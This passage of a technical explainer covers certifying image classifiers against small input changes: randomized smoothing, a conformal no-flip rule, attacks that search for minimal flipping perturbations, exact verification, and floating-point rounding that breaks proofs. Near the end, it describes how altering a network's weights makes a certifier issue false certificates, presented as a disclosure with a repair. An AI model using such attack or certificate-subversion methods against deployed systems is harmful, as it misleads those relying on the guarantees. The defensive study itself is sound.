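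In high dimensions, the noisy copies are far from the original. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has an l2 length of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. The votes therefore reflect how the network behaves far from the image. Cohen and colleagues had to train the base classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images might not classify them correctly.

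The certificate applies only to decisions made by the vote, so the smoothed radius gives no guarantee for a single run of the base classifier.

### The conformal no-flip rule

A flip requires the score gap to be at most √2 times the distance the logits move. If we know how far certain alterations usually move the logits, we can therefore trust decisions with larger gaps. Kalita and Singh turn this into a rule:

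1. Collect n calibration inputs, which need no labels. Apply every alteration of interest to each input, find the greatest distance that any of them moves the logits, and multiply it by √2. We can call the result the input's reach.
2. Choose an error rate β and sort the reaches from smallest to largest. The threshold is the reach in position (n + 1) × (1 − β), rounded up.
3. Certify a new input if its score gap is greater than the threshold.

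With 1,000 calibration inputs and a β of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest reach. If this threshold is 3.2, the rule certifies an input with a gap of 3.5 but not one with a gap of 3.0.

Suppose the rule certifies a new input, but one of the alterations still flips it. The input's reach must then be at least as large as its gap, which exceeds the threshold, so its reach must also exceed at least 951 of the calibration reaches. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its reach is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. Only the top 50 places are high enough, so the probability that the rule certifies an input and an alteration flips it is at most 50/1,001, just under 5%.

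The argument makes no assumption about the network and needs no Lipschitz constant. Once the threshold is set, certifying a new input takes a single evaluation.

Kalita and Singh tested the rule on seven networks pretrained on ImageNet, each with a new last layer for each of four image datasets. They ran each combination of network and dataset three times, for a total of 84 runs, each with 1,000 calibration images and 1,000 test images. They used the six mild alterations from their consistency tests.

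| Error rate β | Images certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run | Accuracy on certified images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | Under 0.01% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

The flip rate stayed below β in all 84 runs, but some certified images did flip. In the worst run with β at 5%, three certified images flipped among the 1,000 test images, compared with the 50 that the guarantee allowed.

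The rule does so much better than its guarantee because a large movement of the logits causes a flip only if it also goes in the right direction and happens to an image with a large gap. The threshold itself was about as accurate as expected. The share of reaches above it was significantly higher than β in 6 of the 84 runs, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

### Limits of the no-flip rule

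The guarantee limits the share of all inputs that are both certified and flip, not the share of certified inputs that flip. With 23.2% of images certified, a β of 5% would permit about one in five of the certified images to flip. The observed rate was about one in a thousand, but the guarantee does not ensure a rate that low.

If the rule certifies few images, the guarantee can hold trivially. On CIFAR-10, with convolutional networks and a β of 5%, the rule certified only 1.2% of images, so no more than 1.2% could be both certified and flipped, however badly the threshold was chosen. The rule was most useful for transformers on STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, where it certified 63.5%.

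A calibrated tolerance also covers only the sampled alterations, at the sampled strengths. One harmless alteration doesn't show that others of the same size are harmless. JPEG compression moved CIFAR-10 images about half as far as brightening did, but it flipped 21.7% of the convolutional networks' decisions, compared with 2.8% for brightening. A change chosen to flip the decision can be smaller than either, so random tests miss weaknesses that an attack finds.

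The guarantee also requires new inputs to resemble the calibration inputs. When Kalita and Singh calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted ones, the rule certified at most 0.8% of the corrupted images. None of the certified images flipped, but the guarantee no longer applied. It also did not formally apply to the retinal scans, because the calibration scans had a different mix of diagnoses.

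### Combining calibration with smoothing

Calibration can also reduce the computation that smoothing needs. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the vote share from the clean image. It then uses calibration images to find an amount to subtract from the prediction so that the result is very likely to be below the true share. If the network predicts 0.93 and the amount to subtract is 0.03, the share used in the formula is 0.90, and σ = 0.5 again gives a radius of 0.64.

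One evaluation replaces up to 10,000, and certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. Preparing the second network takes compute, so the method saves compute overall only after about 100,000 inputs. The method's guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration inputs, which may not be true of an input that an attacker has already altered.

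*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* aims to limit how often a test that takes little compute approves an input whose decision an attacker has flipped. The smoothing formula for vote shares also applies to an error rate averaged over noisy copies, so it limits how much an attacker can raise that rate. With σ = 0.5, a rate of 2.7% on noisy copies of clean inputs can rise to at most 5% after any change of l2 size up to 0.14, so calibrating to 2.7% guarantees a rate of at most 5% for every such change. This guarantee requires inputs to resemble the calibration data only before they are altered.

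| Method, for ImageNet at a radius of 0.14 | Evaluations per image | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% |
| Cheap test alone | 51 | 56.1% |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it fails | 829 | 72.4% |

Fifty of the 51 evaluations are used to make the decision. The combined method certifies slightly more images than ordinary smoothing because its guarantee is weaker. Ordinary smoothing's chance of error comes from the random noise and applies to each image. The combined method's 5% error rate is an average over images, so errors could be concentrated in one class. It is also an average over possible calibration samples, so the rate for a particular sample can be higher.

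### Looking for a smaller change that flips the decision

A successful attack puts an upper bound on the true tolerance. If the reported tolerance is 0.64 and an attack flips the decision with a permitted change of size 0.5, the reported tolerance is too large. If the attack fails, the reported tolerance may still be too large, because the search may have missed a change smaller than 0.64 that flips the decision.

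The ideal attack would find the smallest change that flips the decision. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) describes several approximations. One minimises a weighted sum of the change's size and a penalty that stays positive until the decision flips. It works well but is slow because it has to try many weightings. A faster one searches at a fixed distance from the input, then reduces the distance after a success and increases it after a failure.

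DeepFool, a still faster method, treats the boundaries between classes as flat and jumps to the nearest one. If the decision hasn't flipped, it recalculates the slopes and jumps again, usually finishing in about three jumps. The first jump is the linear estimate, so DeepFool can make the same errors. In the earlier example, where the score changes by x + 4yz, it would report a distance of 3 instead of 1.20, so a false tolerance of 2 would pass this test.

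Brau and colleagues find the exact point where moving an input along the slope crosses the decision boundary, and prove a limit on the error for inputs close enough to the boundary. How close they must be depends on the network's slopes and curvature. In the experiments, this maximum distance is estimated from data, so the resulting tolerance is only as reliable as the estimate.

An attack refutes a tolerance only if it tests what the tolerance covers. To refute a smoothing certificate, it must flip the vote, not just the base classifier's decision. It must also respect any limits on the input, such as pixels taking only whole brightness steps between black and white. Brau and colleagues point out that ignoring these limits can only reduce the smallest change that flips the decision. A certificate for unrestricted changes therefore still holds for real image files, but an attack that ignores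 the limits may fail once its result is rounded to a valid image.

Testing a defence only against attacks that ignore it can give misleading results. Kalita and Singh detected attacked images from changes in a classifier's answers when the images were mildly altered. Their detector scored 0.81 against an attack that ignored it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.09 when the attack also tried to keep the answers stable, although only 6% of these attacks still flipped the decision.

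One flipped input does not disprove a guarantee about averages. With a β of 5% and 1,000 new test images, the no-flip rule allows about 50 images to be certified and still flip. Finding 100 would be strong evidence that the guarantee had failed, most likely because the new images differ from the calibration images.

### Closing the gap with exact verification

A certificate and an attack can bracket the share of stable decisions in a test set, just as they can bracket a single boundary distance. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, brackets this share for a CIFAR-10 network and changes of l2 size up to 0.141. A slope limit certified 46.1% of the images and attacks flipped at least 33.4%, which left 20.5% undecided. Ignoring rounding errors, between 46.1% and 66.6% of the decisions are stable at this radius. Murray suggests that the slope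 limit is too loose for this network.

Exact verification can settle the undecided cases. For a given input and radius, an exact verifier either proves that no change within the radius flips the decision or finds one that does. Repeating the check at different radii narrows the range that contains the distance to the decision boundary. If the distance is between 0.5 and 0.8, a check at 0.65 halves the interval, and five such checks reduce its width to less than 0.01.

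For a ReLU network, such a verifier can split the problem by whether each unit is on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and the check is easy. But 30 undecided units have about a billion combinations, and real networks can have many thousands of units. Verifiers therefore use bounds to rule out groups of combinations at once, as the pixel-count verifiers do with groups of pixels. The worst case can still take very long, because the problem is NP-complete.

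In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and that networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn. Conservative methods, which may fail to certify a stable decision, could handle larger networks. Analysts can save time by running a fast certificate and an attack first, then using exact verification only on the inputs that neither settles.

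### When rounding breaks a correct proof

Jin and colleagues found false certificates caused by rounding in the certificate's own calculation. Murray shows that removing this error is not enough, because the network also rounds when it runs. The tests used a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and has formally verified code, but its proofs assume that the network calculates exactly too.

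Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, meaning that the decision on a certified input flipped within its certified radius. These radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In 16-bit arithmetic, they were between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii researchers normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no false certificates in 32-bit arithmetic.

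Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added 1,000,000 to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost completely cancel. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to 0.03 gives 1,000,000, and subtracting 1,000,000 then leaves 0.

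The altered classifier was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but Murray found a nearby image that flipped the decision for 24 of them, so those certificates were false. Similar changes to a clothing classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 204 and 370 false certificates, respectively.

Using a larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Rounding can make the score jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical, so no finite slope limit covers it. Murray's repair is to subtract a bound on the rounding error from the gap. The certificate is valid if

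gap − L × radius − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where L limits the slope of that gap, E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at any input within the radius. With a gap of 0.50, an L of 2 and a radius of 0.141, 0.218 remains for rounding. Error bounds of 0.05 and 0.06 would leave the certificate intact, but bounds of 0.12 and 0.13 would not.

The program calculates these bounds layer by layer. Each layer can enlarge the error it receives by about as much as it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and it adds new rounding error that grows with the size of the numbers and the length of the sums. The program also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. The bounds can be tightened by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the rounding errors at the input.

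| Test data | Radius | Certified if arithmetic were exact | Certified with rounding bounds | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS particle collisions | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

The repaired method rejected every false certificate that Murray found. It takes only milliseconds per input on a laptop, but it issues fewer certificates. The drop was largest on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are long compared with the radius. It was only 1.2 percentage points for a network of the same design for handwritten characters.

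The repair removed no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the error bounds were too large to certify anything. LipNeXt was trained in a 16-bit format, so this is a concern if it also runs in that format.

Rounding errors are less of a problem for the conformal rule. Its inequality holds for any two lists of logits, including rounded ones, so the measured movements already include the network's rounding errors. Only the threshold calculation and the final comparison need extra care.

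### What a reported tolerance must state

A number such as 0.64 can't be checked or compared without five further facts:

- **The score scale.** A gap of 3 in log-odds is different from a gap of 3 in logits that someone has rescaled. The report should also identify the classifier that produces the score, including any noise, voting or rounding.
- **The norm.** For a count, this means stating what counts as one change.
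- **The kind of change.** The tolerance may cover every change within the norm, only valid image files, or only a list of alterations at fixed strengths.
- **The status of the bound.** It may be a proof, an estimate or the smallest change that an attack found. A proof should come with its assumptions, such as exact arithmetic.
- **The probability.** If the guarantee can fail, the report should give the rate and whether it applies to each input or to an average over inputs.

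The table applies this list to three of the tolerances above. The smoothing example is the one with 1,000 copies, of which 90% agree.

| | Smoothing | No-flip rule | Slope limit with Murray's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score scale | Φ⁻¹ of the vote share, with σ = 0.5 | Logits of the original network | Logits computed in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Norm and size | l2, 0.56 | No input norm; l2 for the logits' movement | l2, 0.141 |
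| Kind of change | Any | Six mild alterations at fixed strengths | Any that the 32-bit format can represent |
| Status | Proof for the smoothed classifier | Proof, if new inputs resemble the calibration inputs | Proof, if the computer rounds in the standard way |
| Probability | At most a 0.1% chance of error for each image | At most 5% of all images certified and flipped, on average | No chance of error from sampling |
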